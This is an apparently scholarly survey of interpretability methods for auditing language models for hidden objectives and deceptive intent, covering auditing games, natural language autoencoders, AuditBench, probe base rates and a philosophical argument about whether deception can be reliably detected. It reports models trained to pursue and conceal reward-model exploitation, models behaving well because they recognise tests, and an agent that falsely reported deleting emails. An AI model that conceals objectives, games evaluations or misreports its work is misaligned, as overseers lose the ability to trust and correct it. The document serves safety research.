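Even without a complete theory, researchers can practise looking for goals by first training a model to have a particular goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams who did not know the model's objective then tried to discover it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training. The model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, first trained on invented documents about a fictional research paper from the University of Oxford. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the automated graders that companies use to train chatbots. Some of the preferences were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others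 were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues tested the model on the remaining five preferences, which it had never been rewarded for following, and found that it acted on them too. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would have no reason to do so, which suggests that this one was pursuing whatever it believed reward models favour.

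Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and techniques such as making the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in concealment had less effect. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data. But the game can't separate the contribution of the weights from that of the data, because the fourth team had neither.

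Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents audit the same model. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's training data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful autoencoder worked partly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. If so, the agents' success depended partly on the autoencoder's training data, and reading the activations contributed less than it seemed to.

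### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that did not depend on the documents. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives a single activation list h from the model under study and writes a few paragraphs z about it. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

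‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

Both start as copies of the model under study. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin by training it on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The finished autoencoders recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

They trained one of these on the model with the hidden objective, using only ordinary text, and gave it to an AI agent that could also talk to the model. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read explanations that described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. Agents could succeed this way without access to the training data.

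So the weights and activations can be enough to find this objective. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, which had trained on the invented documents, so a mention of the Oxford paper could come partly from that training. The result also depended on the layer. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model produced text that mentioned individual biases, but not reward models.

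Agents could find the answer more quickly by searching the training data, if they looked in the right place. Agents with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that also had the later training data did worse, because they expected it to contain the cause of the misbehaviour and mostly searched there.

### How much of the text is invented

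Much of the verbalizer's text is made up, though it reads like a thought log. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic released into separate claims and had a language model judge whether the source text supported each one. They also measured how often a reader who saw only the explanation could answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense.

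| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

An explanation can be useful and mostly false because training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor. In one case the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name but gave three wrong names. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders by the same method, the share of invented content grew as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate of invention in Claude models.

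These percentages measure how often the source text fails to support a claim, not how often claims about the model's thinking are wrong. The claim "the model suspects a test" would count as unsupported if the text never mentioned a test, even if the model did suspect one. People use the tool to get claims like this, which nobody can check against the text. Many of the claims that people can check are made up, which is a reason not to accept the others without further evidence.

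Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. They also look for confirmation by other means. In one case, a tool wrongly returned 492 for a sum, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate method, which traces the influence of features, supported this.

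The researchers couldn't directly check whether the model suspected it was being tested, so they changed conditions that ought to affect that suspicion. They read 50 tokens from each of many transcripts and flagged a transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. This flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, and adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised it. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something like a belief, though the researchers don't treat its value as the model's degree of confidence.

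Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers. The small model Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from explanations of its own activations than from the essay, so the explanations revealed information that the model held but could not readily report. Rewarding true claims in a short final phase of training made the explanations considerably more accurate, but using that reward throughout training made them vague.

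Bazzani and Mossing had less success with a question about causes. When a misleading hint had pointed to the model's wrong answer, they asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. Neither longer training nor better autoencoders improved performance on this test. They cite a similar finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several ways of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. This would seriously limit the search for goals, since claims about a model's goals are largely claims about what it would do in other circumstances.

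### Comparing the tools

One hidden objective in one model is a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from sample conversations. Each was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

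| Tools in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's replies for it, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Making it write the user's messages, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Making it continue plain text, with many prompts | 58.0% |

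The three best methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, with a second model generating varied prompts. Tools that read or alter activations helped with some models. When models had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, they did slightly worse than conversation alone.

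Sparse autoencoders did help the agent discover that one model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs without them and in 8 of 16 with them, after seeing features related to AI governance. But writing the start of the model's replies to many prompts worked in 15 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No tool based on activations revealed this, but making the model write the user's messages almost always did.

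The investigator agent was responsible for some of these failures. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such evidence. Their activation-reading tools also used only 50 generic prompts, and the benchmark did not include natural language autoencoders. Its results are therefore better evidence of how hard these tools are to use well than of how much information the activations contain. In another auditing game, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

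### Finding an objective and ruling one out

The Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a list of words the model is disposed to say, has also produced suggestive results in models with known faults. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. The researchers could recognise these words as significant because they knew what they had trained the models to do. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick them out from many others, and "trick" might also appear when an honest model reads about a fraud. Running the same prompts on a version of the model without the extra training would help show whether a word reflects that training or only the prompt.

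An auditor needs only one good line of evidence to establish that a model has a hidden objective, and can then confirm it by testing the behaviour it predicts. But in AuditBench, adding the "honesty" direction often made models admit to misalignment they did not have, and the auditing agent wasted time on these false confessions. The benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless model, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour to find.

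Showing that a model has no hidden objective is much harder, because the auditor has to know how likely the audit was to find one. Suppose the probability of a hidden objective was p before the audit, and the audit detects such objectives with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining probability is

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

If p is 10 per cent and d is 58 per cent, AuditBench's best overall rate, this comes to about 4.5 per cent. It would be about 8 per cent if d were 22.2 per cent, the average success rate on the hardest group of models. An audit that finds nothing should therefore reassure developers only a little.

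Repeating the audit helps less than you might expect from this formula. If the runs were independent, ten runs with a 58 per cent success rate would all miss an objective about once in 6,000 times. But a tool that can't detect a behaviour will miss it every time, as the activation-based tools did with the model that favoured Anthropic staff, so using different kinds of tool is more useful than repeating runs with the same one.

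Auditors also read only a small part of what they can access. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, they sampled 50 tokens per transcript and detected suspicion of a test less often than Claude openly expressed it. An autoencoder can also miss an objective because it reads the wrong layer, as happened with the reward-model biases.

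Auditors who read every activation in every transcript would still miss what a model does in situations they never created. A goal stored in the weights may become active only on a particular input, and finding that input can be infeasible even for someone who knows the algorithm, as it nearly was for Jane Street's network. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. The Jacobian lens revealed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during some safety evaluations, and removing those representations could bring out previously unseen malicious behaviour.

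Finally, the detection rates come from behaviours that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the kind of narrow training used to plant them changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. An objective that emerged gradually throughout training could be spread more widely and be harder to find, so d might be lower for the objectives that developers most need to rule out.

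## Whether any alignment-relevant state is luminous to a reader of every number

Auditors with full access to a model sometimes find a hidden objective and sometimes miss it. Better tools should raise their success rate, but that wouldn't settle whether there is any alignment-relevant state they could always detect. Williamson's argument against luminosity, in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, uses the example of feeling cold.

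### From dawn to noon

Suppose a woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Divide the morning into moments one millisecond apart, t₀, t₁, …, tₙ. For a morning of six hours, n is 21.6 million. The argument has four premises:

1. She feels cold at t₀.
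2. She does not feel cold at tₙ.
3. Luminosity: if she feels cold at tᵢ, she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold.
4. Margin for error: if she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, she feels cold at tᵢ₊₁.

She feels cold at t₀ by premise 1, so she knows it by premise 3, and she still feels cold at t₁ by premise 4. Applying premises 3 and 4 again shows that she feels cold at t₂. After 21.6 million rounds we conclude that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts premise 2. The first two premises describe the morning, so we have to give up either premise 3 (luminosity) or premise 4 (the margin for error). Williamson gives up luminosity and concludes that at some moment she feels cold without being in a position to know it.

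The argument resembles the puzzle about baldness, in which adding one hair never seems to stop someone from being bald. But premise 4 is weaker than that puzzle's premise. It goes from what she knows to what she feels, so we can't apply it twice in a row without premise 3.

Premise 4 is based on the idea that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. In an example from Srinivasan, someone looks out the window and correctly believes it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen outside that shows a picture of rain. This person doesn't know it is raining, because they would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped. Similarly, if the woman would still believe she felt cold a millisecond after the feeling had gone, her last true belief could easily have been false, so it was not knowledge.

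### Whether belief can stop on time

Safety supports premise 4 only if her belief outlasts the feeling. The blog post *Luminosity Everywhere* (2006) points out that she might stop believing that she feels cold at the exact moment she stops feeling cold. In that case she never has a false belief, and her last true belief may be safe.

*Luminous Margins* (Weatherson 2004) describes how a state could be luminous. Someone who luckily guesses that 193 + 245 = 438 doesn't know it, even though the sum is 438 in every possible case. Safety must therefore depend on what one might have believed instead, as well as on whether one's actual belief is true in similar cases. The guesser's brain state could easily have been a belief that the answer was 338. Now suppose that a single brain state is both the feeling of cold and the belief that one feels cold. The belief then ends when the feeling does, so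 it can never be false. Weatherson calls such states self-presenting. He thinks there may be a few of them, but that knowing where to buy the best Guinness is not one, and he accepts Williamson's argument for every state that is not self-presenting.

Berker needs only the weaker assumption that if someone has reflected carefully and believes they feel cold, then they do feel cold. Berker objects that Williamson can't just assume there is no such connection between belief and feeling, since many philosophers who think feelings are luminous already accept one.

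Williamson's answer allows for such a connection. Even if her belief stops on time, her confidence declines gradually, so a millisecond later she is almost as confident of something false. He holds that she therefore lacks knowledge at the earlier moment. Berker thinks this standard is too strict. A warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot can't change colour in an instant, and people would still be right to rely on it.

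Srinivasan defends both versions of the argument. The first defence is that people who believe something in one situation are disposed to believe it in very similar ones. Someone who thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles would be inclined to think the same of a jar of 999. So even if the woman stops believing when the feeling stops, she could easily have gone on believing a little longer, which makes her earlier belief unsafe. This defence assumes that she can have the belief without the feeling.

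The second defence drops that assumption and is about confidence. Mirra sees a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it, and she believes something only if she is at least 70 per cent confident of it. She is 70 per cent confident that the first row is made up of real barns and 69 per cent confident that the second is. All her beliefs are true, but it would be odd to say she knows the first row is real when she nearly believes the same of the fakes.

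Whether feelings are luminous is still disputed, because the answer depends on how closely feelings are tied to beliefs about them. Rejecting Williamson's argument against luminosity doesn't always mean accepting luminosity. Ramachandran, in *Anti-luminosity*, argues that Williamson's argument fails, but gives a separate counterexample to the claim that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it.

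Srinivasan accepts that the argument doesn't apply to every possible creature. In her example, Henrietta watches a glass drain, and her confidence that it is at least half empty jumps from 0 to 80 per cent at the exact moment when this becomes true, so the condition is luminous to her. A computer's comparison of two numbers also switches exactly at the threshold, unlike human perception.

### A comparison that never blurs

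Many language models store activations in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number above 0.5 is 0.50390625. A program that tests the condition "this activation exceeds 0.5" on a recorded activation returns "yes" for 0.50390625 and "no" for 0.5, and a developer who reads the result can be certain in both cases.

Premise 4 is false here. When the activation is 0.50390625, the developer knows that it exceeds 0.5, although the next lower value the format can represent does not. The developer has no tendency to confuse these two cases, so the condition is luminous to the developer. It is also what the philosopher Smithies calls strongly luminous, because the developer is in a position to know when it does not hold.

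This holds only if the record is exact. If the developer didn't save the activation and has to run the model again, small rounding differences could move a value across 0.5. Judgments about activations close to 0.5 would then need a margin for error, as judgments about the woman's feelings do.

### The link from a number to an intention

Suppose a model intends to deceive its developers, further training gradually removes that intention, and the developers save a copy after every small update. The first copy clearly has the intention and the last clearly lacks it. The developers can read every weight in every copy, so they can tell any two copies apart.

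However, someone can tell two things apart without being able to classify them. Srinivasan notes that a person might hear the difference between French and German without knowing which is French. To classify the copies, the developers need a rule that links numbers to intentions. Suppose they use a probe and count a copy as intending to deceive if its average score on certain prompts exceeds 0.5. They can apply this rule without error. Suppose also that the score falls slightly with each copy and crosses 0.5 after copy 600.

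If the intention really ends after copy 580, the developers are wrong about copies 581 to 600. Their belief about copy 580 is true, but it isn't knowledge, because they hold the same belief about copy 581, where it is false. If the intention lasts until copy 620, they miss it in copies 601 to 620. If it ends exactly at copy 600, they make no mistakes, but a slightly different set of training examples for the probe could have moved the crossing to copy 603. They would then have been wrong about copy 601, so they could easily have held a false belief in a case very similar to copy 600, where their belief is true.

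A margin for error therefore applies here too, even though the developers measure everything perfectly. It comes from a rule that could easily have been a little different, whereas in the woman's case it came from her limited powers of discrimination.

The objections to Williamson don't help the developers. Weatherson's self-presenting states and the connection Berker describes both tie a person's beliefs to that person's own feelings, whereas a developer's belief about a model is not part of the model. Berker accepts that Williamson's argument works for the temperature outdoors, which people judge by an inexact sense, and a model's intention is likewise outside its developers. They could avoid Williamson's conclusion only with a rule that was correct and could not easily have been different, such as one that followed from a complete theory of which activations amount to an intention, but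 nobody has such a theory.

So if knowledge requires safety, an intention to deceive isn't luminous to a developer today. This result is modest, because Williamson's argument guarantees failures only near the boundary, and developers might not mind being unsure about twenty copies out of thousands. It would matter much more if the rule were wrong about clear cases.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why nobody can yet rule this out. To check a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But a model that misleads someone may be carrying out a trained reflex, much as a stick insect misleads predators without intending to. It may also be playing a role the prompt suggested, or the prompt may have changed what it believes, in which case its false statement is sincere.

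In one example, a model summarises loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may plan to hide what it is doing, or only have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly. Researchers can't just train a probe to find out, because they would first have to know how to label this model's summaries.

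We usually infer people's beliefs from what they do and what they want. Smith and colleagues point out that with language models we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the wants, so several combinations can explain the same behaviour. They think that in the worst case the facts may not determine which combination is right. The question of whether a model intends to deceive us would then have no answer. Luminosity would not fail in such a case, because the developers would not be missing any fact.

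### How often an alarm is right

A probe can also have impressive accuracy and still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose a probe detects 95 per cent of the runs in which a model intends to deceive and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. Suppose also that the intention is present in one run in 1,000. In 100,000 runs we should expect these results:

| | Probe fires | Probe stays silent | Total |
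|---|---|---|---|
| Intention present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Intention absent | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9 per cent. In general, if the state is present with probability p, and the probe has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The same arithmetic applies in medicine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a breast-cancer screening test that detects 80 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those with a single positive result have it. Physicians often give a far higher figure because they confuse this probability with the detection rate.

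Reading the probe's score more precisely would not help, because one of the 95 runs with the intention and one of the 999 without it could both score exactly 0.83. A lower false-alarm rate would help. With the same detection rate, half the alarms would be correct if the probe wrongly flagged about one run in 1,000, and 95 per cent would be correct if it wrongly flagged one in 20,000. Requiring two probes to fire would raise the share to about 90 per cent if their errors were independent, but probes trained on the same labelled examples will probably make many of the same mistakes.

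The developers also need to know how common the state is, which they can't read from the activations of a single run. The rate can vary widely between models. *AgentDecept* (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as sorting emails or returning purchases, and put them under pressure with conflicting orders, corrupted files or limits on their tools. An AI judge then compared each agent's report with its actions. It found deception in none of the 472 runs by Claude Opus 5 that it could classify, 1.7 per cent of those by GPT-6 Astra and 24.8 per cent of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If our imaginary probe worked equally well on each model, its alarms would be right about 63 per cent of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 97 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In ordinary use, without the added pressure, deception may be rarer and the share of correct alarms lower.

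The real probes in *AgentDecept* were much less sensitive at a low false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* tested a probe for false claims on 37 Gemini runs that contained them and 295 that did not. In about 98 per cent of pairs with one run of each kind, the probe scored the run with false claims higher. But with a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9 per cent of the runs with false claims. It caught 56.8 per cent at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate and all of them at 5 per cent. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and a run can have many turns. If errors were independent, a rate of 1 per cent per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 18 per cent of honest runs of 20 turns.

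The set-up may explain part of the weakness. The probe read the activations of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed transcripts of Gemini's runs, so it had no access to Gemini's own activations. Probes did better in *Telling FIBS* (2026), where the best probe for each agent caught more sabotage steps than a separate AI monitor did, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Even a better probe needs a very low false-alarm rate if the state it detects is rare.

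An alarm can be useful even if it is right only 9 per cent of the time. It raises the probability that the model intends to deceive from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is a good reason to investigate but not to believe that the model has that intention.

Berker calls a condition lustrous if, whenever it obtains, one is in a position to believe with justification that it does. A justified belief can be false, so this standard requires no margin for error, and Williamson's argument doesn't apply to it. A developer with only our imaginary probe would fall short even of this standard, because the probe misses five of the 100 runs with the intention, and its alarm in the other 95 is too weak to justify the belief.

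### One state under two descriptions

Suppose researchers establish that, in a certain model, intending to deceive consists in having activations within a certain range. A developer who hasn't heard of this discovery could know that the activations are in that range without knowing that the model intends to deceive. Similarly, Lois Lane can know that she is talking to Clark Kent without knowing that she is talking to Superman. The developer knows about the state only as a range of activations, so whether it is luminous to the developer depends on how we describe it.

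Even a logically omniscient reader, who would know at once which two words trigger Jane Street's network, could not establish by calculation on the weights alone that a range of activations is an intention to deceive. Someone would first have to work out what it takes for a system to have an intention.

A developer might try to close the gap by defining "deceptive" to mean that the probe's score exceeds 0.5. Whether a run is deceptive would then be a fact about a number, and it would be luminous for the same reason that "this activation exceeds 0.5" is.

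In *AgentDecept*, the probe fired at the strictest cutoff on only 7 of the 37 runs with false claims. If we defined deception as a score above that cutoff, the other 30 runs would contain no deception. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted queries, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted gone. That user was misled whatever the probe's score was. The definition makes the developer infallible about the score, but the developer could still be wrong about whether the user was misled.

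Smith and colleagues more usefully suggest specifying observable behaviour that a detector should catch in current models, though they accept that this is a different target from strategic deception. A developer can check without the probe whether an agent deleted the emails, and so can discover that the probe was wrong. That would be impossible if the probe's score defined deception, because the score would then be correct by definition.

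### What a system could know about its own states

A developer is always outside the model's states, but the model might be more closely connected to them. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of information: what a system contains, what it uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and what is available when it assesses its own reasoning. In one example, an agent correctly concludes that a program has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns, wrongly in this case, that such investigations are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning when it assesses its own reasoning, but keeps its conclusion.

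Agolli argues that keeping a conclusion can be a sign of competence, because the process that keeps it may respond to signs of sound reasoning that the system's self-assessment cannot use. A state can therefore guide what a system does without being luminous to the system. Claude also often fails to report injected concepts, which counts against assuming that models can always detect their own states.

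Weatherson's self-presenting states would be an exception. A model's intention to deceive would be one only if the same activations were both the intention and the model's belief that it has this intention. Jenkins argues that deliberation may be similar, since someone who completely loses track of the fact that they are working out the quickest way home is no longer working it out. If planning to deceive is like this, a model could not plan to deceive without being in a position to know that it was doing so.

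However, Jenkins is writing about conscious activity, and nobody has shown that planning in a language model has this feature. Even if it did, the model's knowledge would be little use to its developers, because they shouldn't trust the reports of a model that intends to deceive them.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proves a mathematical result about self-knowledge for an idealised program called a logical inductor. The program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it calculates further. These probabilities behave like market prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. Since a mathematical statement can describe a program, the inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

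Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability it gives statement φ on day n. Take a list of statements φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write out efficiently, and bounds aₙ and bₙ, which may depend on the inductor's own probabilities. According to the introspection theorem, for any efficiently computable list of positive margins δₙ that shrinks towards zero, there is a list of positive errors εₙ that also shrinks towards zero, such that for every n:

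- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

Suppose the bounds are 0.7 and 0.9, and the margin on some late day is 0.01. If the inductor gives a statement a probability of 0.75, the inductor is nearly certain that this probability lies between the bounds. If it gives the statement 0.705, the theorem guarantees nothing. Once the margin has shrunk to 0.001, the guarantee covers 0.705 but not 0.7005. On early days the errors can be so large that the theorem is of no use.

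The margins can shrink for ever, but they can't be zero. Suppose that on some late day n, even with no margin, the inductor gives probabilities near 1 to true statements about its own probabilities and near 0 to false ones. Let χ be the statement "on day n, the inductor gives χ a probability below 0.5". If the inductor gives χ less than 0.5, then χ is true, so its probability must be close to 1, which is a contradiction. If it gives χ 0.5 or more, then χ is false, so its probability must be close to 0, which is also a contradiction.

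Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the inductor's probability for such statements instead approaches the threshold, which is 0.5 here. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent at ten o'clock tomorrow" is. Any confident answer would undermine itself, so your probability settles too close to 80 per cent for you to tell whether the scanner will find it above or below.

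An outside reader doesn't have this problem, because once day n has passed, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the probability the inductor assigned to χ and compare it with 0.5. So a reader of the numbers can judge this kind of fact better than the system that produced them. However, language models are not logical inductors, and the theorem concerns probabilities rather than intentions.

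### Which states are luminous, and to whom

In the table, "ruled out" means there is an argument against luminosity, assuming that knowledge must be safe and that the developer's rule could easily have been slightly different. "Only unsupported" means there is no such argument, but also no good evidence that the state is luminous.

| State | Reader | What the reader reads | What else the reader must know | Luminosity |
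|---|---|---|---|---|
| An activation exceeds 0.5 | Developer | The recorded value | Nothing | Luminous if the record is exact |
| A probe's score exceeds its cutoff | Developer | The activations and the probe's weights | Nothing | Luminous, but only as a fact about the score |
| Some text triggers a hidden output | Developer | The weights | The result of a search | Ruled out if the search can be infeasible |
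| A concept is active | Developer | The activations | Which pattern stands for the concept, and where its boundary lies | Ruled out near the boundary, unless a definition fixes it |
| The model believes it is being tested | Developer | The activations | What makes a state a belief, and which activations qualify | Ruled out |
| The model intends to deceive | Developer | The activations | What makes a state an intention, and what the model would do in other circumstances | Ruled out |
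| The model has a goal that is currently inactive | Developer | The weights | Which inputs would activate the goal, and what the model would then do | Ruled out |
| Its own probability lies between two bounds | Logical inductor | Its own program, as described in the statement | How the program's probabilities turn out | Ruled out at the bounds, but nearly certain outside a shrinking margin |
| It intends to deceive | The model itself | Any activations that affect its self-assessment | Whether having the intention includes believing that it has it | Only unsupported |

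## What the cases mean for the promise of interpretability

Few interpretability researchers have promised that developers would always be able to tell when a model intends to deceive them. The best-known promise is weaker and allows for some missed problems. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that his company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

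### Amodei's reasons and the older hope

Amodei argues that developers can't predict or rule out harmful behaviour in a system whose mechanisms they don't understand. Talking to the model is a poor way to check for deceit, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He adds that developers who could see inside a model might be able to block all jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safety rules) instead of discovering them one by one. Lenders could also use AI for mortgage decisions, which the law requires them to explain.

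In the long run, Amodei wanted a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find many kinds of fault, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years, but worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. His optimism came from recent results. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its models, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Its researchers had also traced some circuits. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to activate one for Austin.

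Elhage and colleagues had a more ambitious hope in a 2021 paper that testingthewaters quotes. They wanted to reverse-engineer language models as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code, and they thought this might even help people anticipate the safety problems of models that nobody had built yet. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out that exact access makes this seem possible.

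A method can detect most problems if it usually succeeds, whereas recovering the source code would give developers a complete account that they could search to confirm that no dangerous mechanism is there.

### What the laboratories did next

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites disappointing progress and the difficulty most existing techniques have with the behaviour that now matters, that of large models acting as agents over long chains of reasoning. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers remove one component of a network, others may compensate and hide what it did. Because agents use tools and take many turns, the algorithm to be explained extends far beyond a single run of the network.

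The team now chooses tasks with measurable results, which it calls proxy tasks, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers understood little of the model's internal workings, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Google DeepMind concedes that the direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it, but doubts that this happened.

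The team accepts that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but believes AI can be made safe without it. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the proposal, objects that the team never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. In the team's own example of this problem, a lie detector that catches only models that openly announce their lies could do very well on a benchmark but fail against one that deceives strategically.

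Anthropic has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on 3 December 2026, that the company's interpretability team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also continuing with basic research.

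One reason is that developers have relied on reading what models write, including their reasoning before they answer. This works less well if more of the thinking happens only in the activations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

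These developments make interpretability more necessary, but they aren't evidence that it works. When AI agents audited models with planted behaviours, tools that used activations helped with only some of the models. Based on the published results, Anthropic is very unlikely to meet Amodei's goal by the start of 2027, and would need rapid progress to meet it by the end of that year.

### The critics

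A month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that looking for mechanisms was the wrong approach. They regard large models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts together produce behaviour that a few of them would not. The weather is similar, and meteorologists don't predict it by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which would mean compressing the model by a factor of more than a billion. If such an explanation existed, they argue, a far simpler model could probably have done the same job. Leaving out unusual cases can shorten an explanation, but those are often the cases in which a system becomes dangerous.

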